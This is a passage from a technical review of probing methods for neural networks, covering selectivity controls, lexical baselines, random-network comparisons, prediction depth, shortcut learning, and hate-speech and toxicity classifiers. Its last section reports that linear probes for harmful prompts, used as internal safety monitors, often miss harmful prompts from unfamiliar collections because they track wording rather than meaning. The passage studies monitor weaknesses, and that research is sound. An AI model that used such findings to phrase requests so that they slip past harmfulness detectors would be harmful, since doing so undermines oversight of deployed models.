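Probe accuracy may also fall across layers because the layers compress their input. In *Layer-Wise Input Recoverability in Deep Neural Networks*, Spiridonov, Rahmansetayesh and Baldi (2026) measured how well a linear decoder could reconstruct each layer's input from its output in nine image classifiers. In seven of them, the decoder recovered nearly all of the variance at the first layer but only 10% to 40% at the last, counting only layers whose filters cover more than one pixel. Recovery was more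 consistently related to how strongly each layer compresses its input than to depth. A layer that compresses its input loses details of every kind, so a declining probe curve doesn't necessarily mean that the network discards the probed property in particular. It is uncertain how far this applies to transformers, because their hidden states stay the same size at every layer.

### A late jump

A curve that stays low and then rises sharply near the output suggests that the network needs most of its depth to work out the property, but that property need not be semantic. One task for Jiang's networks was parity, which asks whether a string of zeros and ones has contained an odd number of ones so far. The answer depends on every symbol in the string but has nothing to do with meaning. In Mamba, an architecture that updates a running state instead of using attention, parity was hard to read until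 the last layer and then almost perfectly readable. On the bracket task, accuracy rose gradually in the same architecture, so the shape of the curve varied with the task.

A jump or drop at the last point only can also be an artefact of the software. Jiang notes that, for the GPT-NeoX family of transformers, a standard library function returns the hidden state before each block and then a final one taken after the model's last normalisation step. The last point on the curve therefore uses a different kind of vector from the rest. In other cases, a jump may occur because the information was present earlier in a form that a linear probe could not use.

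### What counts as a high score

Scores are easier to compare when the scale starts at the level of guessing. If *a* is a probe's accuracy and *c* is the accuracy expected by chance, then

chance-normalised accuracy = (*a* − *c*) / (1 − *c*)

Chance-corrected accuracy subtracts the chance rate from the accuracy and divides the result by one minus the chance rate, so guessing scores 0 and a perfect classifier scores 1. The Bloom probes' 90% accuracy on six levels, where chance is 16.7%, becomes (0.900 − 0.167) / (1 − 0.167) = 0.88. A probe with 90% accuracy on a balanced yes-or-no task scores only 0.80 and would need 94% to match them. The word-count classifier's 73% becomes 0.68.

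If one class is more common than the others, *c* should be the accuracy of always giving the most common answer. When Jiang applied the bracket task to program code, where deep nesting is rare, plain accuracy and balanced accuracy (accuracy averaged over classes) differed by up to 0.55.

The part of the score above chance could still come from the probe's own training, from single words, or from the way any network of that design mixes its input. Each possibility needs its own control.

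### Selectivity

Hewitt and Liang tested how much of a probe's score is due to the probe itself. They trained probes to predict parts of speech from ELMo, an older language model with two recurrent layers on top of its word vectors. For comparison, they devised a control task that gives each word in the vocabulary a random tag, which stays the same wherever the word occurs. "Dog", for example, might be tagged as a verb in every sentence. A probe can succeed only by recognising the word from its hidden state and memorising its tag.

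selectivity = accuracy on the real labels − accuracy on the control task

A linear probe on the first layer scored 97.2% on real tags and 71.2% on arbitrary ones, a selectivity of 26.0 points. A small neural network with one hidden layer scored 97.3% and 92.8%, so its selectivity was only 4.5 points. The network was just 0.1 points more accurate on real tags but had a much greater capacity for memorising. Reducing its hidden layer from 1,000 units to 10 raised selectivity to 16.6 points with almost no loss of accuracy. Dropout, which randomly switches off units during training, did not improve selectivity.

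The control also changed the comparison between layers. This table gives the linear probe's results, with control accuracy calculated from the other two numbers.

| Hidden states | Real tags | Arbitrary tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained recurrent network on ELMo's word vectors | 96.3 | 75.7 | 20.6 |
| ELMo, first layer | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| ELMo, second layer | 96.6 | 65.2 | 31.4 |

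Probes on the first layer are slightly more accurate than probes on the second, which are hardly more accurate than probes on an untrained network. However, probes on the second layer are clearly the most selective. Hewitt and Liang suggest that probes rely on word identity where it is easy to find and have to use something else where it is not.

*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020), by Pimentel and colleagues, objects that the control task is too unlike language. "Love" can be a noun or a verb in real text but has only one tag in the control task, so the best way to solve that task is pure memorisation. Li and colleagues question whether accuracy on random tags reflects only the probe, since hidden states contain word identity and therefore most of what the control task requires.

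Control tasks are hard to apply to content classifiers because, as Belinkov points out, they were designed for labels on single words, and it is unclear how to extend them to whole sentences. Researchers often shuffle the labels among the training texts instead, as Leung did. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey, defines a control task as assigning random labels to inputs. This differs from the original test, in which words recur in the test data with the same arbitrary tags, so a probe that memorises the tags can score well. Shuffled text labels contain no rule that carries over to new texts, so even a probe that memorises very well should score at chance. "Selectivity" then amounts to little more than accuracy minus chance. On a balanced yes-or-no task it should not exceed about 0.5, yet Leung reports a peak of 0.73 for plain sentiment. The control probe must have scored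 0.27 or less there, far below chance, which is another sign of how noisy the small test set is.

A better substitute attaches random labels to a suspected shortcut. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) does this for position. Its probes predict whether transplanting a hidden state from a model's written reasoning will succeed, and states from early in the reasoning succeed more often. One control gives all states at the same position the same random label. A second shuffles the real labels among states at the same position, so the real probe can beat it only by using differences between those states. All 50 probes beat this second control, by an average of 0.284 AUROC in one model and 0.263 in the other. A similar control for toxicity data would shuffle labels among posts that contain the same slur or come from the same source.

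### Lexical baselines and unseen words

A lexical baseline tests for word cues directly. It is a classifier that uses only word or n-gram counts and is trained and tested on the same data as the probe. The usual version uses TF-IDF, which gives less weight to words that occur in many texts.

lexical lift = probe accuracy − accuracy of the lexical baseline

*When Probing Accuracy Saturates, Fragility Resolves* (Reblitz-Richardson, 2026) shows how closely probe scores can follow this baseline. Reblitz-Richardson used four sets of sentence pairs to probe 37 snapshots from the early training of OLMo-2 1B, a 16-layer language model. The probe scores below are averages over all layers.

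| The two sentences differ in | Lexical baseline | Training step where probes reach 0.70 | Probe accuracy at step 36,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| one morally loaded word ("betrayed" / "greeted") | 0.86 | 1,000 | 0.960 |
| one positive or negative adjective | 0.80 | 2,000 | 0.976 |
| one or two mild words whose moral weight depends on context | 0.63 | 5,000 | 0.769 |
| grammatical correctness | 0.59 | 6,000 | 0.774 |

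Probes succeed earlier in training on tasks that word counts can solve better, and their final scores are much higher on the two tasks that word counts solve best. A researcher who looked only at the first row might conclude that the model learns about morality almost immediately, when the probe may only be detecting words such as "betrayed".

The third set was designed to reduce this problem. One of its pairs describes a judge who accepts a gift to free either an "innocent" or a "guilty" prisoner. For a stricter test, Reblitz-Richardson trained probes on three of the four kinds of pair in this set and tested them on the fourth, which uses almost entirely different key words. In the fully trained model, the probes scored 0.848 and the lexical baseline scored 0.598.

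Reblitz-Richardson concludes that the model represents moral value in context. The result is strong evidence that the probe isn't relying on memorised words, but word similarity could still explain part of it. "Guilty", "hurt" and "humiliate" are all unpleasant words, and a probe may pick up unpleasantness in general. Word counts treat the three as unrelated, so a probe at layer 0, which would reflect their similarity, is the fairer comparison for this test.

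Splits with disjoint vocabulary, where no key word occurs in both training and test data, have the same weakness. They stop a probe from memorising the test words, but its score is **w** · **x** + *b*, so words with similar vectors get similar scores. A probe trained on "wonderful" will probably also classify "glorious" correctly. Leung's sentiment probe had perfect accuracy at layer 0 despite such a split. If a toxicity dataset keeps some slurs out of training, a probe may still recognise them because their vectors resemble those of the slurs it was trained on. Researchers have since applied lexical baselines to probes for harmful content as well.

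### Random networks and the dead salmon

In 2009, neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations and ran the standard analysis. Some points in its brain appeared to respond to the emotions in the pictures because the analysis involved many comparisons and did not correct for their number. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) argues that research on neural networks produces similar artefacts. In its opening example, probes on an untrained BERT with random weights predict the sentiment of film reviews better than chance.

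A depth profile also involves many comparisons. With 27 layers and a 5% threshold, the probability of at least one false alarm would be 1 − 0.95²⁷, or about 75%, if the layers were independent. The true probability is lower because they are not independent, but a single layer that stands out may still be a false alarm.

The proposed remedy is to compare the trained network with copies that have random weights. A researcher makes *B* random copies, trains a probe on each and computes

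*p* = (1 + number of copies that score at least as well as the trained network) / (*B* + 1)

If 3 of 100 random copies do as well, *p* is 4/101, or about 0.04. On film reviews, every layer of the trained BERT beat guessing by a wide margin, but none differed significantly from 100 random copies, although the later layers showed an upward trend. Random copies can do well because they still give each word its own vector, so the average over a review retains much information about which words occur, and words are good predictors of sentiment.

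Probes for parts of speech were most accurate in the middle layers, as in earlier studies. Only the middle-layer probes were significantly more accurate than probes on random copies of the model. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* warns that this does not mean the other layers lack the information, because much of it is already in the embeddings and remains after a random copy processes them.

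A third experiment kept the trained embeddings of Pythia-160m, a small model, and randomised only the layers above them. Probes that predicted the latitude and longitude of places from their names already explained about 45% of the variance at layer 0. This fell to 38% by the end of the network with random layers but rose slightly with the trained ones. Comparison with a random network can therefore measure what training contributed, but it cannot separate wording from meaning, since training improves the representation of both.

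### Description length and conditional probing

Two probes with the same accuracy may have needed very different amounts of evidence. Voita and Titov take this into account in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020). They ask how many bits it would take to send all the labels to someone who already has the hidden states. In one version, the sender transmits the labels in batches, and after each batch both sides retrain the probe on everything sent so far. The cost is

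description length = −Σ log₂ (probability that the current probe gives to the correct label)

With two equally likely labels and no useful probe, encoding 1,000 labels takes 1,000 bits. Suppose probes at two layers both become perfect, one after 50 examples and the other after 500. The code length is then roughly 50 bits for the first layer and 500 for the second, although a plot of final accuracy would show them as equal. Voita and Titov report that code length does not need the careful tuning of probe size that selectivity does. However, it measures only how easily a probe can extract a property, and the presence of a slur is very easy to extract.

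Conditional probing, which Hewitt and colleagues introduced in 2021, measures what a layer adds to the words themselves. It trains one probe on the hidden states of layer 0 and layer *l* together, and a second on layer 0 with zeros in place of layer *l*:

gain from layer *l* = performance with layers 0 and *l* − performance with layer 0 alone

This control differs from subtracting one point on the curve from another. Suppose that a probe on layer 0 labels 80 of 100 posts correctly, and a probe on layer 10 also labels 80 correctly but makes different mistakes. The curve is level, so subtraction gives a gain of zero. If a probe with access to both layers labels 95 correctly, layer 10 has added information that the words did not provide in usable form, enough to label 15 more posts correctly. For Leung's plain sentiment, the gain would be zero at every layer because layer 0 leaves no errors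 to correct. For negated sentiment, it should be about 0.5 from layer 8 onwards. Of these controls, this one most directly addresses the question about content classifiers, although a positive gain could still come from word order or format.

### When accuracy has reached its ceiling

Once a curve reaches 1.000, accuracy can't distinguish one layer from another. Jiang points out that the "best layer" on such a plateau depends only on how the software breaks ties. Reblitz-Richardson proposes a second measurement for this situation, called fragility. It uses the probe that has already been trained, adds random noise to the test items' hidden states and increases the noise until accuracy collapses:

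critical noise σ* = the smallest σ at which accuracy falls below 0.6

σ is the standard deviation of the noise in each dimension, and the basic version uses the values 0.1, 0.3, 1, 3 and 10. A low critical noise means the layer is fragile, with test items lying close to the probe's decision boundary.

In the simple case where every item is on the correct side of the boundary at distance *d*, the expected accuracy is Φ(*d*/σ), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. This falls to 0.6 when σ is about 4*d*, so critical noise is proportional to distance, which depends on the size of the hidden states. If one layer's vectors are eight times as large as another's but arranged in the same way, its critical noise is eight times as high, even though the property is no better separated.

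In OLMo-2 1B, mean accuracy on the morally loaded words was about 0.95 from step 4,000 of training onwards, but critical noise kept falling, from 18.3 to 4.7 by step 36,000. By then it was seven times as high in late layers as in early ones. However, the typical size of the hidden-state values also grew about eightfold from early to late layers. When Reblitz-Richardson rescaled each layer to the same size, the ratio shrank to about 2 and the decline during training disappeared (13.8 at the start of the period, 15.0 at the end). Reblitz-Richardson therefore recommends rescaled values for comparisons between layers, such as depth profiles. The same caution applies to Raimondi and Gabbrielli, who cite growing distances between the average hidden states of neighbouring Bloom levels as evidence that the levels separate with depth. Unless corrected for size, these distances can grow simply because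 the vectors get larger.

The best evidence that fragility measures something accuracy does not comes from a fine-tuning experiment. Reblitz-Richardson trained separate copies of the model on fables and fairy tales, on repeated statements such as "Stealing is wrong", and on text by Darwin. Probe accuracy was almost the same across the three copies (0.740, 0.750 and 0.750). The copy trained on repeated statements was the most fragile, and it remained so after a correction for scale, with a critical noise of 1.37 against 1.75 for the stories and 1.87 for Darwin. The 95% confidence interval for the difference from the stories, 0.01 to 0.91, only just excludes zero.

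Low fragility also isn't evidence that a probe responds to meaning. Reblitz-Richardson notes that shortcuts, such as whether a sentence is about a person or an electrical circuit, easily tolerate noise. A slur that separates toxic from harmless posts by a wide margin would make a layer look robust for the same reason.

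## Do shortcuts settle at earlier layers than meaning?

Most of the evidence on Premise 1 so far comes from general language models, which learn to predict words. Developers train a content classifier to predict a single label, and the training data often contain both the intended feature, such as an insult, and a shortcut that also predicts the label, such as a swear word that occurs mostly in insulting posts. If the premise holds inside such a classifier, posts that it labels by the shortcut should get their label at an earlier layer than posts that it labels by meaning. Testing this requires measuring depth separately for each input, because every point on a depth profile averages over a whole dataset.

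### Prediction depth

Baldock, Maennel and Neyshabur (2021) introduced such a measure for image classifiers in *Deep Learning Through the Lens of Example Difficulty*. It uses k-nearest-neighbour probes. The probe at a given layer finds the 30 training examples whose hidden states at that layer are closest to the input's, and returns their most common label.

An input's prediction depth is the earliest layer where the probe at that layer and all later probes agree with the network's final answer. If every probe agrees, the prediction depth is 0.

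Suppose a toxicity classifier has five layers after the embedding and labels the post "Nice work, genius" as toxic. The votes in this table are invented.

| Layer | Toxic neighbours out of 30 | Probe's answer | Same as the final answer? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 17 | toxic | yes |
| 1 | 12 | harmless | no |
| 2 | 10 | harmless | no |
| 3 | 19 | toxic | yes |
| 4 | 25 | toxic | yes |
| 5 | 29 | toxic | yes |

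The prediction depth is 3. The match at layer 0 doesn't count, because the probe outputs at layers 1 and 2 differ from the final answer.

The probes behind a depth profile are trained to predict the correct label, whereas prediction depth concerns the network's own answer, right or wrong. Prediction depth is therefore more closely tied to the classifier, although agreement with the nearest neighbours doesn't prove that the network's answer depends on what they have in common. Nearest neighbours also depend on the whole vector, a limitation they share with the distance test by Rizwan's group.

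### Early answers are usually good answers

Baldock and colleagues trained two convolutional networks (ResNet18 and VGG16) and a fully connected network on four image datasets. They trained 250 copies of each network on each dataset, each copy on a random 90% of the training images. In ResNet18, the average prediction depth rose with the apparent difficulty of the task, from items of clothing to house numbers, photographs in 10 categories and photographs in 100 categories. Images with a depth of 0 were typical members of their class, while those with the highest depths were mislabelled or visually confusing.

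Prediction depths were highly consistent between copies of the same network with different random seeds. They also correlated across architectures, more strongly between the two convolutional networks than between VGG16 and the fully connected network.

Early answers were also more stable and more likely to be correct. To measure stability, Baldock and colleagues looked at the copies that had not trained on a given image and measured how many gave the most common answer. Images with a lower average prediction depth had a higher minimum level of agreement. An early decision is therefore a poor warning sign, since most early decisions in these networks were early because the image was easy.

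Baldock and colleagues describe one group of exceptions as images that look like a different class. The networks labelled these images early, consistently and almost always wrongly. For example, ResNet18 classified birds in flight against a blue background as aeroplanes, probably because the background worked as a shortcut.

Baldock and colleagues distinguished misleading images from easy ones by comparing each image's prediction depth when it was in the training data with its depth when it was left out. Easy images had low depths both times. Misleading images had a low depth when left out and a high depth when included, because the network then had to connect them to a label they did not resemble. An auditor could copy this test only by retraining the classifier. Even then, the test would probably miss a shortcut that gives the right answer, such as a slur in a toxic post, because the depth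 would be low both times.

An answer that emerges only in later layers is not a reliable sign of deeper understanding either. Baldock and colleagues gave 40% of the images in one dataset random labels and trained VGG16 on the result. For these images, probes in early layers tended to return the original class, while those in later layers increasingly returned the random label, which the network had memorised.

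The training method can also change the layer at which classes separate. In a smaller experiment on photographs of horses and deer, Baldock and colleagues changed the loss function and the optimiser so that training no longer rewarded confident answers. The classes then separated only in the very last layers, and accuracy fell from 87.6% to 69.5%. The images and labels were the same, so a more abstract task cannot explain the later separation.

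### When a network ignores the shortcut

Murali, Puli and colleagues (2023), in *Beyond Distribution Shift*, directly compared a shortcut's depth with that of the intended feature, which Baldock's group could not do because they had not planted shortcuts. Murali's group used "dominoes", pairs of small images placed one above the other. The lower image is the intended feature, and the upper image is a shortcut that matches the label perfectly in the training data. They measured the average prediction depth for each kind of image and trained ResNet-18 on six combinations. They then blanked out the upper half of the test images to see whether the network could still classify them without the shortcut.

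| Shortcut (average depth) | Intended feature (average depth) | Accuracy without the shortcut |
|---|---|---|
| aeroplane or car (6.8) | coat or dress (3.9) | 99.0% |
| digit 0 or 1 (2.2) | coat or dress (3.9) | 50.8% |
| aeroplane or car (6.8) | Japanese character (5.0) | 98.3% |
| digit 0 or 1 (2.2) | Japanese character (5.0) | 50.5% |
| aeroplane or car (6.8) | digit 0 or 1 (2.2) | 99.5% |
| white patch on a character (1.1) | digit 0 or 1 (2.2) | 68.8% |

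With both halves visible, accuracy was at least 98.9% in all six cases, so an ordinary test would not have revealed any difference. Where the shortcut had the higher depth, the network hardly relied on it, and Murali and colleagues call such shortcuts benign. Where its depth was lower by 1.7 or 2.8 layers, accuracy without it fell to the level of guessing. In the last row, where the gap was only 1.1 layers, accuracy averaged 68.8%, with a spread of 20 points over four runs. The same small gap apparently led to heavy reliance on the shortcut in some runs and much less in others.

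Their theoretical argument uses the idea of usable information, which is the information about the label that a particular family of models can actually extract from the input. For one input it is

usable information = log₂ (probability of the correct label, given the input) − log₂ (probability of the correct label, without the input)

If a model gives the correct label a probability of 0.5 without seeing a post and 0.9 after seeing it, the post supplies log₂ 0.9 − log₂ 0.5, or about 0.85 bits, of usable information. Murali and colleagues show that, under certain assumptions, a dataset with a shortcut contains more usable information than similar data without it if its average prediction depth is lower. They conclude that a large enough gap in depth makes a network more likely to learn the shortcut. They don't say how large the gap must be, and three harmful examples are too few to estimate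 it.

The condition concerns the difference between two depths, so a low average depth alone can't show that it is met. An auditor would also need to measure the depth of the intended feature in data without the shortcut. For a toxicity filter, that data might be toxic posts without swear words or other giveaways, but collecting them requires some idea of what the shortcut is. Murali and colleagues therefore treat an early peak in the distribution of prediction depths as a reason for suspicion, then check which part of the image the network responds to.

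### A shortcut can be easy without being early

A network may rely on a shortcut instead of a more predictive feature because the shortcut is easier to extract. *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning* (Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes a feature's predictivity, the probability that it points to the correct label, from its availability, which is how easily a network can extract it from the input. A swear word may be less predictive of toxicity than the meaning of the whole sentence but much more available.

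They created artificial inputs by adding two features together:

input = *a*ₛ · shortcut value · **u** + *a*꜀ · intended value · **v**

**u** and **v** are random directions, and *a*ₛ and *a*꜀ set the size of each feature. The intended feature matched the correct label 90% of the time. When the shortcut was 64 times as large but matched the correct label only 85% of the time, the networks relied on it more than an optimal classifier would. This bias grew with the number of layers. It was small in linear models and larger in networks with nonlinear units, and a mathematical analysis of simplified two-layer networks showed the same difference. ResNet-18 had a similar bias on pictures of coloured circles and squares, where the larger shape could dominate the network's predictions even when that shape's colour was less predictive.

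This explains why training may favour a shortcut, but it also weakens the link between shortcuts and early layers. In the artificial data, both features were linearly readable from the input. A linear probe could therefore recover either at layer 0, and the depth profiles would both be flat and would not show which feature the network relied on. Nearest-neighbour probes would behave differently, because a feature 64 times as large counts about 4,096 (64²) times as much in the squared distance. Prediction depth would therefore probably be low for answers that follow the shortcut, so whether a shortcut appears early can depend on the type of probe.

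Hermann and colleagues also varied how many nonlinear steps it takes to recover each feature, and the bias was stronger when the intended feature needed more steps. This case is closer to the difference between a slur and an ironic insult. But their experiments used artificial vectors and images, so how large the effect is in text classifiers is an open question.

### Explicit and implicit hate

Hate speech allows a natural comparison in text because explicit hate uses slurs and open insults, while implicit hate relies on insinuation, stereotypes or irony. Proskurina, Carpentier and Velcin (2025), in *HatePrototypes*, compared the two in BERT and OPT-125M, a small language model that also has 12 layers. They fine-tuned a separate copy of each model on each of four datasets.

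At every layer, they averaged the hidden states of 500 hateful and 500 harmless training posts, which gave one "prototype" vector per class. They then compared each test post with both prototypes, using cosine similarity, and stopped at the first layer where

|similarity to hateful prototype − similarity to harmless prototype| ≥ δ

The post gets the label of the closer prototype. If the difference never reaches the threshold δ, the label comes from the last layer. The exit layer resembles prediction depth, but it is the first layer where the difference reaches δ, and the label might still change in a later layer.

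| Dataset | Kind of hate | Average exit layer, BERT | Average exit layer, OPT |
|---|---|---|---|
| HateXplain | explicit | 9.75 | 9.47 |
| OLID | explicit | 10.71 | 8.85 |
| Implicit Hate Corpus | implicit | 10.50 | 8.53 |
| Social Bias Inference Corpus | implicit | 10.48 | 10.15 |

Proskurina and colleagues conclude that detecting implicit hate requires later layers, but these averages hardly support that. In BERT, the two implicit datasets average only 0.26 layers later than the two explicit ones, and in OPT the difference is 0.18 layers. An explicit dataset has the latest exits in BERT, and an implicit one has the earliest in OPT. The paper's discussion also gives OPT's average on the Social Bias Inference Corpus as 8.5, but that figure matches the table's value for the Implicit Hate Corpus.

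The average exit layers are similar partly because Proskurina and colleagues chose δ separately for each dataset to save about 20% of the layers without losing more than one point of F1. In a 12-layer network, a 20% saving means an average exit at layer 9.6, whatever the dataset. The averages therefore can't show that explicit and implicit hate need equal depth.

The better evidence is the distribution of exits in OPT for one implicit dataset, the Social Bias Inference Corpus, and one explicit dataset, HateXplain. At about the same overall saving in computation, most posts from the Social Bias Inference Corpus exited between layers 9 and 12, while a substantial share of HateXplain posts exited earlier. But F1 levelled off at a similar average exit for both datasets, around layer 10, with a threshold of 0.125 for the implicit dataset and 0.05 for the explicit one. This suggests that implicit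 posts need a wider margin before an early answer is safe, but not necessarily more layers.

Explicit hate was also hard to classify at layer 1. In BERT, the prototype classifier's macro-F1 at that layer was 61 on HateXplain and 49 on OLID, compared with 77 and 80 at layer 12. OPT's highest layer-1 score across the four datasets was 57, on the Implicit Hate Corpus. Proskurina and colleagues used BERT's marker token and OPT's last token, which may explain the low scores after only one layer of attention.

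### Toxicity and truthfulness

The clearest sign of an early wording cue in text comes from Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026). In *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?*, they trained linear probes for toxicity, sentiment, reasoning and truthfulness on Gemma-2-2B, a general language model. They then replaced the model's feed-forward steps with transcoders, which approximate each step's output as a sum of a few learned features. They traced the connections between these features to estimate how much each one contributed to a probe's score on a particular text.

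For toxicity, two features in the first layer accounted for most of the signal. One responds to derogatory remarks about a person's intelligence or sanity and was present for about half the texts. The other responds to strong swear words and slurs. These features already predicted how far a text would fall on the toxic side of the probe's boundary, even though Palit and colleagues had chosen paired texts to isolate toxicity from keywords. For truthfulness, the most informative features were mostly in the middle layers.

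Premise 1 predicts that order, but the middle-layer features were not clearly about truth. One of the most informative features responds strongly to the names of cities and countries, because many false statements in the dataset put a place in the wrong country or named the wrong capital. Another responds to factual claims written in the style of a news agency. A middle-layer feature can therefore still reflect the topic or style of the dataset.

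The order also reverses with a different measure. Palit and colleagues define a "belief point" as the layer where the average probe score for positive examples rises most steeply. With layers numbered from 0, this point came later for toxicity than for truthfulness in both Gemma-2-2B (layer 22 versus 14) and Llama-3.2-1B (layer 14 versus 1).

The two results are compatible, because a cue can enter at the first layer and become much stronger near the end. The probe score can also rise because hidden-state vectors grow in norm with depth, which also affected the fragility measure. The early belief point for truthfulness in Llama-3.2-1B deserves little weight, because the average score there was only 0.11 and removing the features specific to the probe hardly changed it.

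### Simple and complex concepts

In *Exploring Concept Depth*, Jin, Yu and colleagues (2024) claim more broadly that language models acquire simple concepts in early layers and complex ones in deeper layers. They trained linear probes on every layer of nine models from the Gemma, LLaMA and Qwen families, using nine datasets that cover facts, sentiment, sarcasm, hate speech and reasoning.

Two points summarise each curve, and both depend on the ratio of the accuracy at each layer to the accuracy at the layer before. The jumping point is the first relative depth where this ratio is at least 1.1. The converging point is described as the place where accuracy levels off, but defined as the last relative depth where the ratio is within 0.03 of 1. For example, a curve with accuracies of 0.60, 0.70, 0.80, 0.81 and 0.81 at layers 0 to 4 has its jumping point at layer 1. It levels off at layer 3, but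 its converging point as defined is layer 4. Read literally, the formula picks the final layer of any curve that ends flat, so the published converging points presumably come from a different calculation.

The main conclusion is also partly circular. Jin and colleagues call a dataset easy if probes reach high accuracy in early or middle layers and complex if they succeed only in deep layers or not at all, so complex datasets need more depth by definition. As an independent check, they had three chat models answer the same items directly. The models were right on only 65% of CommonClaim, a set of statements about common knowledge, which made it the second hardest of the nine datasets. Yet probe accuracy on CommonClaim became stable in early layers, and Jin and colleagues class it as easy. They also class the sarcastic headlines as easy, although these were the third hardest for the chat models,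 at 66%.

For hateful tweets, probe accuracy was essentially stable from the initial layers and reached up to 0.8. Jin and colleagues say the models "have already understood the tasks in shallower layers". But as with other flat curves, the probes may only have picked up cues in the wording. When comparing model families, Jin and colleagues also mention hateful tweets as a case where some models converged at much deeper layers.

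One of their side experiments shows that depth can easily change while meaning stays the same. They put a meaningless string, "aaa" or "bbb", in front of each text, chosen at random regardless of the label. This made Gemma-2B's accuracy curves for film reviews and sarcastic headlines level off at later layers. Reducing the model's weights to 8-bit precision had a similar effect.

### Shortcuts that need several layers

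The shortcuts so far are all single words or visible patches, but a shortcut can also depend on how words combine. *Will You Find These Shortcuts?* (Bastings, Ebert and colleagues, 2021) mentions film-review classifiers that largely ignore the rest of a review when it contains a rating such as "3 out of 10". The "3" alone is little evidence of the review's sentiment, and the same words in another order would not be a rating.

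Researchers planted artificial shortcuts in film reviews and in Wikipedia comments labelled for toxicity. In one version, each altered text contains two invented tokens, and the label is 0 if one particular token comes first and 1 if the other does. BERT and an older recurrent network learned this rule and simpler ones, averaging above 99.9% accuracy on texts whose labels the rules determine. Copies of the models trained without the altered texts scored 50%.

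As in the exclusive-or example, neither word counts nor a linear probe on mean-pooled vectors at layer 0 can detect the rule, if those vectors contain no position information. The network first has to combine information from two places in the text. Bastings and colleagues did not measure at which layer this happens, but probe accuracy for such a shortcut would have to start at chance and rise at later layers, as researchers expect for meaning.

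Even a shortcut based on a single name can take effect in later layers. In *Short-circuiting Shortcuts*, Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens (2025) trained GPT-2 to classify film reviews after inserting one actor's name into some positive reviews and another's into some negative ones. Planting a name in about 0.3% of the training reviews was enough to reduce accuracy on positive reviews from 84% to 54% when the "negative" actor's name replaced the original one.

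Eshuijs and colleagues then replaced the internal signals of individual components with those from reviews that contained a neutral name. The first feed-forward layer added information about the planted name to its hidden state. Attention heads in the last two of the 12 layers then used that information to push the output towards the associated label. Switching these heads off reduced the average loss of accuracy from 30 points to 6. The shortcut therefore starts in the first layer but changes the answer only in the last two. Eshuijs and colleagues did not calculate prediction depths, but a positive review that the model labels negative because of the planted name would probably have a high one.

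## Do accurate probes for harmful content track meaning or wording?

In most of the shortcut experiments so far, researchers planted the shortcut and knew where to look for it, but datasets of harmful prompts contain shortcuts that nobody planted. Researchers usually take the harmful examples from one collection and the harmless ones from another, and the two differ in vocabulary, phrasing and format as well as harmfulness. A probe can learn any of these differences and still score highly on test items from the same two collections. This casts doubt on Premise 2, that the score reflects the network rather than the probe or the dataset.

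Probes for harmful content often reach high accuracy. Liu, He and colleagues, in *Quantifying Large Language Model Attacks Through the Lens of Model Cognition*, report up to 99% in intermediate layers and infer that safety-relevant features persist inside a model even when it complies with a harmful request. *Harmfulness Propagation Dynamics* reports that the hidden states of harmful prompts move steadily further along a "harm direction" between layers 8 and 32, while those of benign prompts stay near zero. It presents this as support for the idea that harmful intent emerges with depth. But a probe that had learned only the vocabulary of harmful prompts could produce either result.

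### Accuracy on familiar and unfamiliar prompts

Wang and colleagues tested whether such probes still work on prompts from other sources. They used seven instruction-tuned models from the Gemma 3, Llama 3.1 and Qwen2.5 families, with 4 to 72 billion parameters. The harmful prompts came from seven public collections, and the harmless ones came from two lists of everyday instructions (Alpaca and Dolly) and two sets of factual questions. The probe was a support vector machine, which separates two classes by the widest margin, and its input was the last token's hidden state at the last layer.

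Accuracy was above 98% throughout when test and training prompts came from the same two collections. Wang and colleagues then trained probes on Alpaca and one harmful collection and tested them on three new collections. The table gives the range across the seven models, in per cent.

| Harmful training collection | Same collections | Dolly (harmless) | HarmBench (harmful) | AdvBench (harmful) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
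| BeaverTailsEval | 99.2–100.0 | 79.2–87.6 | 10.5–30.5 | 12.1–43.4 |
| ForbiddenQuestions | 98.8–99.4 | 89.0–95.2 | 0.0–7.5 | 0.4–15.2 |

Each new collection contains only one class, so accuracy on Dolly is the share of harmless prompts that the probe classifies as harmless, and accuracy on the other two is the share of harmful prompts that it catches. The probes classify nearly every prompt as harmless. Guessing would catch half of the harmful prompts, so a catch rate near zero means that the probes consistently place these prompts on the harmless side of the boundary. Grammar may be part of the reason, because AdvBench and HarmBench consist largely of commands, as Alpaca does, while many of the ForbiddenQuestions prompts are questions. A probe that had learned to tell questions from commands would classify most harmful commands as harmless.

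These figures probably overstate the loss, because they depend on a fixed threshold. If all scores from a new collection are lower by the same amount, accuracy can fall sharply even though harmful prompts still score higher than harmless ones. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (Tsatsos, 2026) reports such a shift in probes trained on XSTest, the set that pairs "kill a Python process" with "kill a person". A threshold that caught 90% of XSTest's unsafe prompts caught only 19% to 34% of the toxic prompts in OR-Bench, another benchmark. Yet the same probes ranked toxic OR-Bench prompts above harmless ones with an AUROC of 0.67 to 0.84.

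More varied training data may also help. In *Prompted to Discriminate*, David and Fomin (2026) tested probes on 13 safety benchmarks, leaving each one out of training when testing on it. For Llama 3.1 8B, AUROC on HarmBench was about 0.81, whereas the probes that Wang and colleagues trained for that model caught 7.5% or 29% of HarmBench prompts. The studies used different measures as well as different training data, so the gap has more than one possible cause. Still, some of what a probe learns carries over to new sources.

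Wang and colleagues also trained a naive Bayes classifier, which uses only counts of words and short word sequences. Its accuracy on familiar datasets was between 84% and 100%, and mostly above 95%. They take this as a sign that the probes learn similar surface patterns, but the scores alone don't show this. When word counts are enough to classify nearly the whole test set correctly, a probe that uses meaning will score almost the same as one that uses wording. A probe's 98% accuracy on these datasets is therefore not evidence that it uses meaning.

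### Harmless prompts in harmful phrasing

A more direct test changes a prompt's content but keeps its form. Wang and colleagues had GPT-4o, an OpenAI language model, replace the harmful words in each prompt with similar-looking harmless ones, without changing the grammar or length. For example, "How to make a bomb" became "How to make a bread". They then had GPT-4o paraphrase the harmless prompts, which changed the phrasing but kept the content harmless.

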